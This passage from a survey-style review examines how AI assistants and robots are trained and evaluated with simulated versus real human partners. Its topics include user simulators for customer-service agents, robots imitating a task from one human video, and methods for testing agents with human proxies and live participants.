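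The researchers then ran 50 of these tasks twice, once with the simulated user answering and once with a real person. The robot succeeded 29 times with the simulated user and 27 times with the person, although the person's answers averaged only 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user. The extra failures occurred mainly when a short answer did not identify the right object. For instance, "the white one" would not help if two of the clocks were white.

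Fifty tasks are enough to rule out a very large drop in success with a real person, but not a moderate one. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 23 percentage points worse with a person to 15 points better. Because the tasks were the same, a paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the number of tasks on which the two outcomes differed, which Mi and colleagues do not report. They also do not say how many people took part, referring only to "a real human user". If one person gave all the answers, the test shows almost nothing about how much success varies from person to person.

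The robot was trained on 30-word answers but could still work with four-word ones, which is encouraging. The task may have made this easier, since a few words are often enough to choose between objects the robot has already found. The researchers acknowledge that real users may change their goals partway through or only hint at what they want, which their simulated user does not do.

### Customers who make it too easy

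People typically give short answers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this and other differences between real and simulated users on a much larger scale in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

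They compared communication style, how much information customers gave and when, how they dealt with uncertainty, and how they reacted when things went wrong. These are some of the differences between people and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
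| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only those, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, replied in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight.

For each feature, the researchers scored the similarity between the simulator's value $M$ and the human value $H$ as

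$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores about 48. The researchers averaged such scores within each kind of behaviour, then combined them with measures of how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. On the resulting 0 to 100 scale, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

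The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. These rates come from an automatic check of the final database, which poorly reflects what customers thought. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check.

Simulated users who volunteer too much also teach an assistant that must infer goals to draw the wrong conclusion when a user doesn't mention something. Suppose half of all customers care about colour. Simulated customers who care mention it immediately 95 per cent of the time, but real ones do so only 40 per cent of the time. If a customer says nothing about colour, the probability that they care is about 5 per cent for a simulated customer and 38 per cent for a real one. An assistant trained with the simulated customers would therefore have little reason to ask about colour.

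Some of the measurements are rough. The researchers detected behaviours by matching words and phrases, and counted signs of frustration whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The people were acting out assigned tasks, and GPT-5 screened their conversations for poor role-playing. When checked against 51 conversations labelled by hand, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject awkward customers, the real gap is larger than measured.

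### Stronger models are not reliably closer

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones tended to resemble people more, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's scores fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's fell from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. A likely reason for the declines is that companies train these models to be clear and helpful, and a more helpful model may act less like a typical customer.

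Telling the model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its politeness moved towards the human level, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The study tested only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work.

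### Does realism produce a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether an unrealistic simulated user could still teach an assistant everything it needs. They trained copies of a small language model in conversations of up to five user turns, changing only the simulated user. The simulated user was given the purpose of the conversation, but the assistant was not. Two other language models, also given the purpose, scored each conversation to provide the reward.

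One kind of simulated user was an ordinary model told to role-play. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to talk with the assistants and choose between them. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, plus or minus 4.2 points, so the training made no detectable difference to people's preferences. The assistant trained with the WildChat model won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the original and 57.3 per cent with the assistant trained with the role-player.

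This is the best evidence here that the choice of simulated user affects how an assistant does with real people, and it also shows the danger of testing without them. On an automated benchmark, every assistant trained with a role-player beat the original, winning between 55.4 and 61.3 per cent of comparisons. A larger role-playing model made little difference, while the assistant trained with the largest WildChat model won 75.0 per cent. The benchmark probably favours the WildChat models somewhat, because its tasks come from the same collection.

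The result is hard to reconcile with a finding by Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained in much the same way as the WildChat model, scored only 62.0 for its resemblance to people, below most of the role-players. It included 4.8 details such as order numbers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The tasks may explain the difference. A simulated airline customer has to follow a detailed brief, which small models trained to imitate users do badly, while a simulated WildChat user needs only a general purpose. A simulator that is good for training a chatbot may therefore be a poor choice for training an assistant whose user has a precise hidden goal.

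### Training the simulated user first

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users that are realistic and also follow the brief they are given. They trained the simulators in three steps, starting from language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict the human side of conversations from 21.2 million examples. They then learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies.

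The last step was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which taught difficult behaviour. GPT-5.6 had sorted the awkward things people did in the 2,155 conversations into 13 types, such as judging an answer by a standard they had never mentioned, adding requirements after work had begun, or refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator played a customer who either showed one of these behaviours or, in a third of cases, none in particular. Its reward for a conversation was

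$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5},$$

where $e$ measures whether the behaviour appeared, $p$ whether it came at a suitable moment, $n$ how natural the conversation was, and $c$ whether it fitted the facts of the case. The program halved the reward if the simulator described its assigned behaviour instead of acting it out, as the larger model did in 41 per cent of its first conversations.

The larger MIMESIS model scored 80.2 on a version of Zhou and colleagues' index without the ratings. Osim-8B, an earlier specialised simulator, scored 80.4, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and people scored 91.8. Without the training in difficult behaviour, the larger MIMESIS model scored 73.9. A language model acting as judge could still tell MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89 per cent of the time.

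Phan and colleagues put more weight on how well MIMESIS reproduces the difficulty of real customers, but their figure for real customers may come from an older agent. They state that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time with leading language models as customers. Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. If the human figure is from GPT-5.2, part of the gap may exist because the newer agent is better, and a simulator that brings the newer agent down to 63.6 per cent may be harder to serve than real people.

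The researchers tested whether MIMESIS is a useful training partner by freezing it and training an agent with it on five kinds of task, including travel planning and persuasion. They trained another agent in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both agents with nine unfamiliar simulated users on the same five kinds of task and three new ones. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

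The simulator's private thoughts can help too. After each of the agent's replies, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thought and next message, and writes a note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates every word of the original reply. Training reinforces each word with weight

$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid H, h) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big),$$

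where $y$ is the word, $H$ the conversation so far, $h$ the note, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 5$, a word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.03. Coaching raised the average score to 31.1. The finished agent sees neither the thoughts nor the notes, much as AssistanceZero saw the true house only in training.

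All nine users in that test were language models. Real people contributed recorded conversations and the success rate used for comparison, but they did not talk to the trained agents. Success with unfamiliar simulators may still be a reasonable sign of success with people. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the WildChat model, while the assistant trained with the WildChat model coped with unfamiliar role-players. People also preferred that assistant, but the study with people included only two trained assistants.

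## Robots that learn a task by watching a person

People often find it easier to show a task than to describe it. In *one-shot imitation*, a robot sees a single demonstration of a task that it did not practise in training, and then has to perform it. For example, a person might put a plum into the middle of three different bowls. The robot then gets a plum and the same bowls in new positions, and has to work out that the person was choosing that particular bowl rather than the middle position.

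### What changes when the demonstrator is a person

Most of the assistants described so far received their partner's moves directly as data. A robot that watches a person receives only video, so its likelihood has an extra factor. If $v$ is the video, $m$ a possible movement and $\theta$ the goal, then

$$p(v \mid \theta) = \sum_m p(v \mid m)\,\pi_D(m \mid \theta).$$

Here $\pi_D(m \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the demonstrator makes movement $m$ given $\theta$, as in earlier sections, and $p(v \mid m)$ is the probability that the movement looks like $v$ on camera. The robots in this section don't calculate this formula, but it separates two ways training can fail to prepare them for people.

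A person looks and moves differently from a robot. An arm in a sleeve doesn't look like a metal gripper, and the person may be in another room with different lighting. Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* that people are often faster than robots, use both hands and sometimes do two tasks at once. These differences in appearance, body and motion are called the *embodiment gap*. The video also doesn't record motor commands, and commands for a human arm would be useless anyway to a robot with six joints and a gripper.

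The robot can then fail in two ways. If it sets the plum down gently in the wrong bowl, it has misread the task. If it drops the plum beside the right bowl, it has read the task correctly but failed to carry it out. A survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction between working out what a new task requires and turning that into suitable physical action. A plain success rate combines the two:

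$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right task}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{right task}).$$

Only the first term on the right measures goal inference, and few studies report it.

### A simulated arm in place of a person

The easiest way to get human demonstrations is to simulate them. In *Learning One-Shot Imitation from Humans without Humans*, Bonardi, James and Davison (2019) built a 3D model of a human arm with 26 joints and used it for all the human demonstrations in training. The two tasks were to put an object into one of three containers and to push one of two objects to a target. For the placing task, they simulated 15 demonstrations by the human arm and 15 by a robot arm for each of 2,280 combinations of containers, for a total of 34,200 by each arm.

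The researchers covered the arm and everything else in the scene with random textures and varied the lighting, the camera position and the size of the objects. This is *domain randomisation*, which was also used to vary the worlds in GoalCycle3D. If the arm is tartan in one video and marbled in the next, the network cannot rely on the arm's surface, and a real arm's appearance is just another variation.

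One network compresses the first and last frames of a demonstration into a code $z$ of 20 numbers. A second network receives the code and the robot's current camera image, and learns to produce the movements that the simulated robot made in the same task. To keep different tasks apart, training also penalises the first network by

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.1 - z \cdot \bar z_{\text{same}} + z \cdot \bar z_{\text{other}}\big),$$

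where $\bar z_{\text{same}}$ is the average code of other demonstrations of the same task and $\bar z_{\text{other}}$ is that of a different task. The penalty disappears once the demonstration resembles its own task more than the other one by a margin of 0.1.

| Task | Simulated arm, simulated robot | Real person, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Placing | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Pushing | 87.6% | 84.7% |

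The drop is small, and with only 72 real trials per task it could be chance. The researchers also replaced the simulated demonstrator and the simulated robot at the same time, so the results don't separate failures to read the person from failures to carry out the task. Some of the lost trials may have come from a real gripper slipping, in which case the robot read people better than the success rates suggest. When the person gave the placing demonstrations on a tablecloth that the robot's own table lacked, the robot succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials, one trial fewer than without the cloth.

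The simulated arm was crude but enough to prepare the robot for a real one, and a further test shows that it was necessary. The researchers trained another version with videos in which the object floated to its container by itself. This version succeeded with real people 39 per cent of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

This is encouraging for training with artificial demonstrators, but the robot had little to infer. The network saw only the first and last frames, so the person's speed, route and hesitations could not affect the result. The method prepares a robot for changes in $p(v \mid m)$, how a movement looks, and avoids most changes in $\pi_D$ by ignoring the movement. It could not learn a task where the order of steps matters.

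### Demonstrations of nothing in particular

In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) removed even the meaningful tasks from training. Their program scatters everyday objects in a simulator, picks random points on or near them, and moves a gripper from point to point, sometimes with an object attached. The resulting *pseudo-demonstration* resembles a household task but usually has no purpose. The program then moves the objects and repeats the same sequence relative to them. Given some of these pseudo-demonstrations, the network has to predict the gripper's movements in another one.

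In principle, a robot that has learned to find what several demonstrations have in common doesn't need to know in advance which tasks people care about. After training on roughly 700,000 generated trajectories, the network succeeded in 71 per cent of trials across 24 simulated tasks. Three other designs trained on the same data succeeded in 34 to 38 per cent.

After a little extra training with real demonstrations, it performed 16 everyday tasks on a real robot, such as stacking bowls and putting a kettle on a stove. Its average success rate was 88.75 per cent with two demonstrations of each task. But a person gave these demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The robot recorded its own movements, so there was no embodiment gap.

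Vosylius and Johns also tried demonstrations with a bare human hand, using a handwritten rule to convert the hand's pose into a gripper's. They report similar success on simple jobs such as picking up and placing an object, and worse results on complex ones, but give no figures. The method is therefore good evidence that artificial demonstrations can teach a robot to interpret a real person's choice of task, but it provides very little evidence about whether the robot can learn by watching that person.

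A robot that learns this way also depends on the demonstrator to show which details matter. When the objects in the test had different shapes from those in the demonstrations, the success rate was 40 per cent after one demonstration and 90 per cent after four with different objects. From a single demonstration, the robot can't infer whether the person gripped a box by its edge because the task required it or because the edge was nearest.

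### Pairing clips that nobody matched

A small amount of human video can help with differences in how people and robots move, but filming a person and a robot doing the same long sequence of tasks is slow. RHyME, a method by Kedia and colleagues, doesn't need these paired videos. For their real kitchen experiment, they collected 40 robot recordings, each containing three tasks in a row, and about 15 minutes of video of a human hand doing short tasks in no particular order.

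The program cuts each robot recording into short clips and finds the most similar human clip for each. It joins the human clips into an imaginary video of a person doing what the robot did. The robot then trains to produce its recorded movements from either the robot's recording or the imaginary video.

Everything depends on how the program measures similarity. Comparing single frames fails when a person does two tasks at once, because no robot frame shows both. RHyME instead uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match all the frames in one clip with all the frames in another:

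$$d = \min_M \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} M_{ij}.$$

$C_{ij}$ measures how different robot frame $i$ is from human frame $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight the program assigns to that match. Every frame in a clip must receive an equal share of the weight, so none can be left out.

Suppose the robot moves a kettle for half of a clip and turns on a light for the other half. One human clip shows both tasks at once, and each of its frames differs from every robot frame by 0.3. Another human clip shows only the kettle task, and its frames differ from the robot's kettle frames by 0.1 and from its light frames by 0.9. A program that looks for the single closest frame would select the kettle clip. Optimal transport correctly selects the two-task clip, because it gives that clip a distance of 0.3 and the kettle clip a distance of 0.5.

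Kedia and colleagues first tested this with artificial demonstrators in a simulated kitchen. The easiest demonstrator moved exactly like the robot but looked like a floating sphere. Another lifted objects that the robot would drag, and the hardest did two tasks at once. When shown the hardest demonstrator, RHyME completed 53 per cent of the demonstrated tasks. XSkill, an earlier method that trains on robot videos and relies on its network representing human videos in a similar way, completed 1 per cent.

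With a real human hand, the researchers counted attempts and completions separately. The figures below are for ten videos that showed combinations of tasks the robot had not practised:

| Method | Demonstrated tasks attempted | Demonstrated tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 50% | 33% |
| RHyME | 83% | 67% |

RHyME did not attempt about one task in six and attempted but failed to finish about another one in six, so misreading the demonstration caused about as many failures as poor execution. Better reading explains most of RHyME's lead over XSkill, since RHyME completed four fifths of the tasks it attempted and XSkill completed two thirds. XSkill never tried to turn on the light when a person demonstrated it. In the new combinations, RHyME always tried to turn it on and succeeded nine times out of ten.

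These numbers come from a test with only four possible tasks, all of which the robot had practised, so it only had to recognise which three the person did and in what order. The robot recordings also had to include the transitions from one task to the next. Still, this is one of the few methods that deals directly with a person's style of movement as well as their appearance.

### Learning from thousands of human recordings

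The best-known early method used far more human data. For *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (2018), Yu, Finn and colleagues recorded 2,941 demonstrations by humans and the same number by a robot under human control. The tasks were placing, pushing, and picking up an object to place it elsewhere.

The meta-training described in earlier sections keeps the network's weights fixed while it adapts. This method changes them slightly after each video. If $\theta$ now stands for the network's initial weights and $v$ for the human video, the weights for the new task are

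$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\psi(\theta, v),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Ordinary imitation would use a loss that measures how far the robot's actions are from the demonstrator's, but the video contains no actions to compare. The researchers therefore made the loss $L_\psi$ a small network that also learns. In training, the program adjusts the weights using a human video, checks the adjusted network against a robot demonstration of the same task, and changes both $\theta$ and $\psi$ so that the next adjustment works better. In effect, the loss learns which parts of a human video should change what the robot does.

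The researchers tested the robot with unfamiliar objects and a person who had not appeared in the training videos:

| What the robot used | Placing | Pushing | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that watched the video | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Final image only | 36.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Learned loss | 93.8% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The placing task had three containers, so the first two methods did about as well as guessing. Yu and colleagues think those methods needed more data. Bonardi and colleagues' results with the simulated arm make this plausible. Their network saw only two frames but reached 88.9 per cent in placing, with about 26 times as many human-arm demonstrations for that task. The two studies used different robots and objects, so the gap between 88.9 and 93.8 per cent doesn't show that real recordings are better.

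Yu and colleagues then retrained the robot for pushing with human videos filmed by phone in another room, in front of ten backgrounds. For the test they sorted the failures by cause:

| Background in the human video | Successes | Wrong object | Right object, failed push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| New background A | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| New background B | 24 | 4 | 5 |

A new background hardly affected the robot's ability to push, but made it choose the wrong object more often. Even this understates the misreading, because only two objects were on the table. If the robot reads a video correctly with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of $k$ objects at random, it picks a wrong one with probability

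$$(1 - r)\,\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

With new backgrounds, the robot chose the wrong object in 9 of 66 trials, or about 14 per cent. If it guessed between the two objects whenever it failed to read a demonstration, and half of those guesses were right, then it failed to read about 27 per cent of the demonstrations. There were too few trials for a precise estimate, but a test with two options can make a robot seem to understand people better than it does, because correct guesses count as successes.

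### One human video in 2026

The most striking results of 2026 came from systems trained on a huge amount of robot data and a modest amount of human video. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, and then on 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings. In the first stage, one robot recording served as the demonstration for another of the same task, so most of the robot's practice at following a demonstration came from watching robots. A version that skipped this stage performed poorly when a person gave the demonstration.

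HOST has to allow for differences in speed. If a person finishes in four seconds and the robot needs twelve, matching the two by the clock is hopeless. Even matching them by the fraction of time elapsed fails if the person hurries through one step and lingers over another. During training, the program instead looks for the cheapest path through all possible pairs of frames. If $c(i,j)$ is the cost of matching human frame $i$ with robot frame $j$, the cost of the best path to that pair is

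$$R(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{R(i-1,j-1),\; R(i-1,j),\; R(i,j-1)\},$$

with a smoothed version of the minimum in practice. The path can pause in either video but never go backwards. Compared with points that people had marked by hand, this matching was wrong by 0.6 per cent of the task on average, while matching by elapsed time was wrong by 7.9 per cent.

When performing a task, HOST first estimates how far through the demonstration it is. It then predicts what its own cameras should record next if it keeps up with the person, and chooses movements that would produce those images. On new tasks, the full system succeeded 62 per cent of the time. A version that went straight from the video to movements succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and one that received the whole video at once, without matching the stages, succeeded 21 per cent of the time.

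The two earlier one-shot methods that Chen and colleagues rebuilt for comparison reached at most 19 per cent with the same videos. Programs that received written instructions reached at most 17 per cent, or 56 per cent after further training on 50 robot demonstrations of each task. Collecting those demonstrations and training on them took at least four hours per task, while recording a human video took about 29 seconds. HOST's training took far longer, but it happens only once.

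This is a large advance over choosing between three bowls, since the 50 new tasks required skills that were absent from the training data. But it is weaker evidence of goal inference, because HOST can take a written instruction along with the video, and the paper's description of how it performs a new task includes one. If the instruction names the task, the video is mainly needed to show how to do it. Programs that had only instructions did poorly, which suggests that working out how to do the tasks was the hard part.

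*One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the robot a written instruction. Its method, CapPro, needed only 65 human videos in training because it started from a robot controller that already had many skills. One human video for each of 26 new tasks raised the controller's average success rate.

Huang and colleagues propose a test to separate the two sources of information, which is to change only the evidence that defines the task and see whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly. For HOST, this would mean keeping the same objects and a vague instruction, and showing one video of a person folding a towel and another of the person hanging it up. The *HOST* paper reports no such test. The older experiments with containers come closer, since the robot could learn which container to use only from the video.

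### Few demonstrators, all of them careful

These studies tested many objects but few people. Yu and colleagues used one new demonstrator in their main experiment. Bonardi and colleagues, Kedia and colleagues, and *HOST* don't report how many people were filmed. The number of trials can also overstate the human evidence. In *HOST*, the robot attempted each of 50 new tasks 20 times, always from a single video of that task, so the 1,000 attempts reflect only 50 demonstrations. If one person made all 50, the results can't show how much success varies between people.

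The demonstrators also knew what the robot needed. Yu and colleagues' demonstrations lasted three to eight seconds, and in each one a person moved the right object to the right place. That makes them closer to deliberate teaching than to ordinary housework, where someone might pick up a bowl, put it down to answer the phone and come back for a different one. *HOST* tested robustness by changing the lighting, the objects and the room, and by having someone move an object while the robot was working. Success fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. None of these changes altered how the demonstrator behaved.

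In the formula at the start of this section, researchers have varied $p(v \mid m)$ widely and $\pi_D$ very little. Kedia and colleagues' simulated demonstrators are the clearest exception, but even they never made a mistake.

Mistakes would probably affect the methods differently. Suppose a person puts a plum into the wrong bowl, notices, and moves it to the right one. Bonardi and colleagues' robot would see only the plum's final position and might well choose correctly. HOST follows the demonstration stage by stage, so it could repeat the mistake and then the correction. It could also copy the repetition when a person repeats a step for emphasis, as some of the teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments did. Ignoring the movement makes a robot more tolerant of errors but unable to learn procedures. To learn procedures without copying mistakes, a robot would have to recognise which movements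 the person meant it to copy.

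## Testing the agent with real people

An agent that copies a few careful demonstrators may still fail with the next person it meets. To find out how well an agent works with people in general, researchers can screen out weak versions using inexpensive artificial partners, then test each of the best ones with people it has never worked with. In both stages, they should record which goal the agent inferred as well as how many points it earned.

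### Start with human proxies

The simplest human proxy is a replayed recording, like the one Bhoopchand and colleagues made of a team member. A recording can't react to what the agent does. That hardly mattered in their sphere game, where the expert's route didn't depend on the agent, but it would ruin a test in the fruit game, where the recording also couldn't correct the assistant. If the assistant picked up a lemon that the recorded person had been about to collect, the recording would still walk to the empty cell, which a real person would not do.

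A cloned player can react, but it drifts away from human play as its errors build up. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* cloned Hanabi players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then had the clones play with copies of themselves. In this version of the game, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. The two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the three-player clones in 76 and 66 per cent.

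The researchers repaired the clones with further self-play and a penalty for straying from the original clone. Afterwards, fewer than 0.4 per cent of scores were zero, but the two-player proxies' accuracy at predicting people's moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63 per cent.

The repaired proxies gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about the cards they played. But these checks compare the proxies only with recordings and with the clones they came from. The researchers acknowledge that the ultimate test is to have people play with the proxies, which they have not yet done. The proxies also represent a narrow group, the regulars of one website who share conventions. These players averaged 23.4 points out of 25 in the two-player games that the researchers released, so an agent that plays well with them might confuse a beginner.

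Developers can also tune an agent to a proxy's quirks without meaning to. To prevent this, the challenge keeps its proxies on a private server, asks entrants to register their experiment in advance and allows each one a single run of 1,000 games. A team with its own proxies could get some of the same protection by setting one aside until the end.

### Do proxy scores predict scores with people?

The most direct evidence comes from Overcooked. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared how five training methods ranked with people and with three kinds of artificial partner: a clone of recorded players, a set of self-play agents, and a set of partners designed for the study. To make the third kind, they trained up to 194 candidates with hidden rewards for events such as picking up a dish, much as in hidden-utility self-play (HSP), and kept up to 30 whose ideal teammates behaved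 most differently from one another.

They scored an agent with each generated partner by

$$\frac{J(\pi_A, \pi_i)}{J(\pi_i^*, \pi_i)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the partner and $\pi_i^*$ is the best teammate the researchers could train for it. An agent that earns 40 points with a slow partner who could have earned 50 gets 0.8, while one that earns 60 with a fast partner who could have earned 120 gets 0.5. An ordinary average would give the fast partner more influence.

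For the human ranking, 145 people each played with seven agents in two kitchens. The table shows how closely each artificial ranking of the five methods matched it, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Partners in the test | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generated partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clone of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

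This favours the generated partners, but five methods is a very small sample. A random ordering would reach 0.60 or more about 17 per cent of the time. Every kind of partner also ranked the agents trained by self-play last, as expected. Without those agents in the ranking, the Counter Circuit figures become 1.00 for the generated partners, 0.20 for the clone and −0.80 for the self-play partners. Testing with the clone there could identify a bad agent but was little help in choosing among decent ones.

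The generated partners may also favour HSP, which trains with similar partners. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second with the generated partners but third with people. In Counter Circuit it ranked first with both, so any bias did not change its rank there.

Proxies are therefore useful for discarding weak assistants but unreliable for choosing the final one. They may not even be useful for discarding weak assistants when the assistant has to infer the goal, because the assistants in these games already knew it.

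### Bring in strangers

The live participants should come from outside the team, since people who built an assistant know which movements it responds to. The team should give each participant a goal and check that they understand the task. Siu and colleagues, for example, asked people questions about pictures of the game before they played. After a practice round, participants should work with the assistants in random order without being told which is which.

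Even when names are hidden, people may recognize an agent by how quickly it moves. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents with human experts in a Hanabi experiment where everyone played under a random username. The agents also paused before moving, and tended to pause longer when the choice was less clear, so that their speed would not identify them.

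It also matters when participants learn whether their partner is a person or a program. Participants in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) learned this after the games but before they rated their partner, so the knowledge could have affected their ratings but not their play. Telling people after the questionnaire is safer, unless the researchers want to study the effect of knowing.

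Several people should also play with each trained copy of the assistant. Woodward and colleagues paired each of ten people with a different, separately trained assistant. If one pair did badly, we can't tell whether the person was hard to read or the assistant was poorly trained.

### What to compare the score with

A score with people means little by itself. Four comparisons help to explain it:

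| Comparison | What the gap isolates |
|---|---|
| The person with the assistant, and the person alone | Whether the assistant helps at all |
| The training partner with the assistant, and the person with the assistant | Everything lost when a person takes over |
| The person with an assistant told the goal, and the person with the normal assistant | The cost of having to infer the goal |
| The person with an expert human helper, and the person with the assistant | How much better a skilled observer does without being told the goal |

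The assistant that knows the goal is most useful when it plays with both kinds of partner. Suppose the average scores were as follows:

| | With the training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant told the goal | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Assistant that must infer the goal | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The normal assistant scores 0.6 points lower with people than with the training partner. The informed assistant scores 0.3 lower, and since it can't misread the goal, that drop comes from coordination or from people playing worse. Comparing how people and the training partner each score alone helps separate those two causes. Having to infer the goal lowers the score by 0.2 points with the training partner and by 0.5 with people. The extra 0.3 is due to people's goals being harder for this assistant to infer.

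The two assistants should otherwise be the same. An assistant trained from the start with the goal in view may have different habits, which would also affect its score. A cleaner test is possible when the assistant has an explicit estimate of the goal. In the Minecraft study, for instance, researchers could replace AssistanceZero's estimate with the true house. The assistant would then have to plan using search, because its policy head doesn't take the estimate as an input.

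An expert human is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit. In the 2022 Hanabi experiment, both agents scored higher than the human experts overall, although expert participants did better with a fellow expert. The order of play can also inflate the human expert's score. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), eight people played Overcooked with all the AI agents before playing with an expert, so they had the most practice when they played with the expert.

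Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this by including the expert in the random order. They also gave each participant a different house, so the human helper could not learn the goal from an earlier session.

### Record the inferred goal

An assistant that always infers the right goal but keeps getting in the person's way can earn the same average score as one that works smoothly but sometimes collects the wrong fruit. To tell them apart, the researchers need the probability $b_t(\theta)$ that the assistant gives to each goal after every move.

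Some assistants output these probabilities. For others, researchers can train a small classifier to read the goal from the network's memory, much as Zhang and colleagues did for a partner's skill. A classifier fitted to games with the training partner may be inaccurate with people, so researchers should check its predictions against what the assistant does, such as which fruit it collects first.

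Counting right and wrong guesses ignores how sure the assistant was. If $\theta^*$ is the true goal, a better measure is cross entropy, here the average of

$$-\log b_t(\theta^*).$$

When there are two possible goals, an assistant that assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the wrong one receives a penalty of 0.92, and one that assigns it 99 per cent receives a penalty of 4.6. The larger penalty is appropriate because the second assistant will act on its mistake and take longer to abandon it.

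Sometimes an assistant fails because a person's first steps fit both goals, so no assistant could infer the right one. Researchers can find these cases by showing a replay to other people and asking them what the goal was. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, in which observers ticked every gem they thought a character was likely to want. If observers find the goal and the assistant doesn't, the assistant missed evidence in the person's steps.

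That experiment paid observers $1/N$ of a bonus if they ticked $N$ gems and one was correct. The rule was meant to encourage calibrated answers, but it rewards people for hiding their doubts. Someone who thinks one gem is 60 per cent likely to be correct and another 40 per cent expects 0.6 of the bonus for ticking just the first and 0.5 for ticking both. Asking for percentages and paying according to the logarithmic score above would reward honest answers.

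An average can also hide a split between good games and very bad ones. On the leaderboard of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the two-player Other-Play agent has a mean of 13.9 but a median of 19, which suggests that a minority of very bad games pulled the mean down. An assistant that misreads one goal in eight could show the same pattern, so the full distribution of scores is worth reporting.

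### Probe the unusual cases

Ordinary games may contain few of the situations in which an assistant is most likely to fail. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first tried to measure robustness in Overcooked by having people play with the agents, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples. They used *unit tests* instead, a software engineering term for small checks with a known right answer. In one test, the partner stops moving, and the agent passes if it takes over the partner's work.

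The researchers ran each situation from several slightly different starting positions, because a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter. To check that the tests were reasonable, they also ran them on a hand-designed planning agent, which passed 95 per cent of the unusual-partner tests that required no memory. None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent on the full suite. Training an agent from more varied situations improved its test results but lowered its average reward, so choosing by average reward would have favoured the less robust agent.

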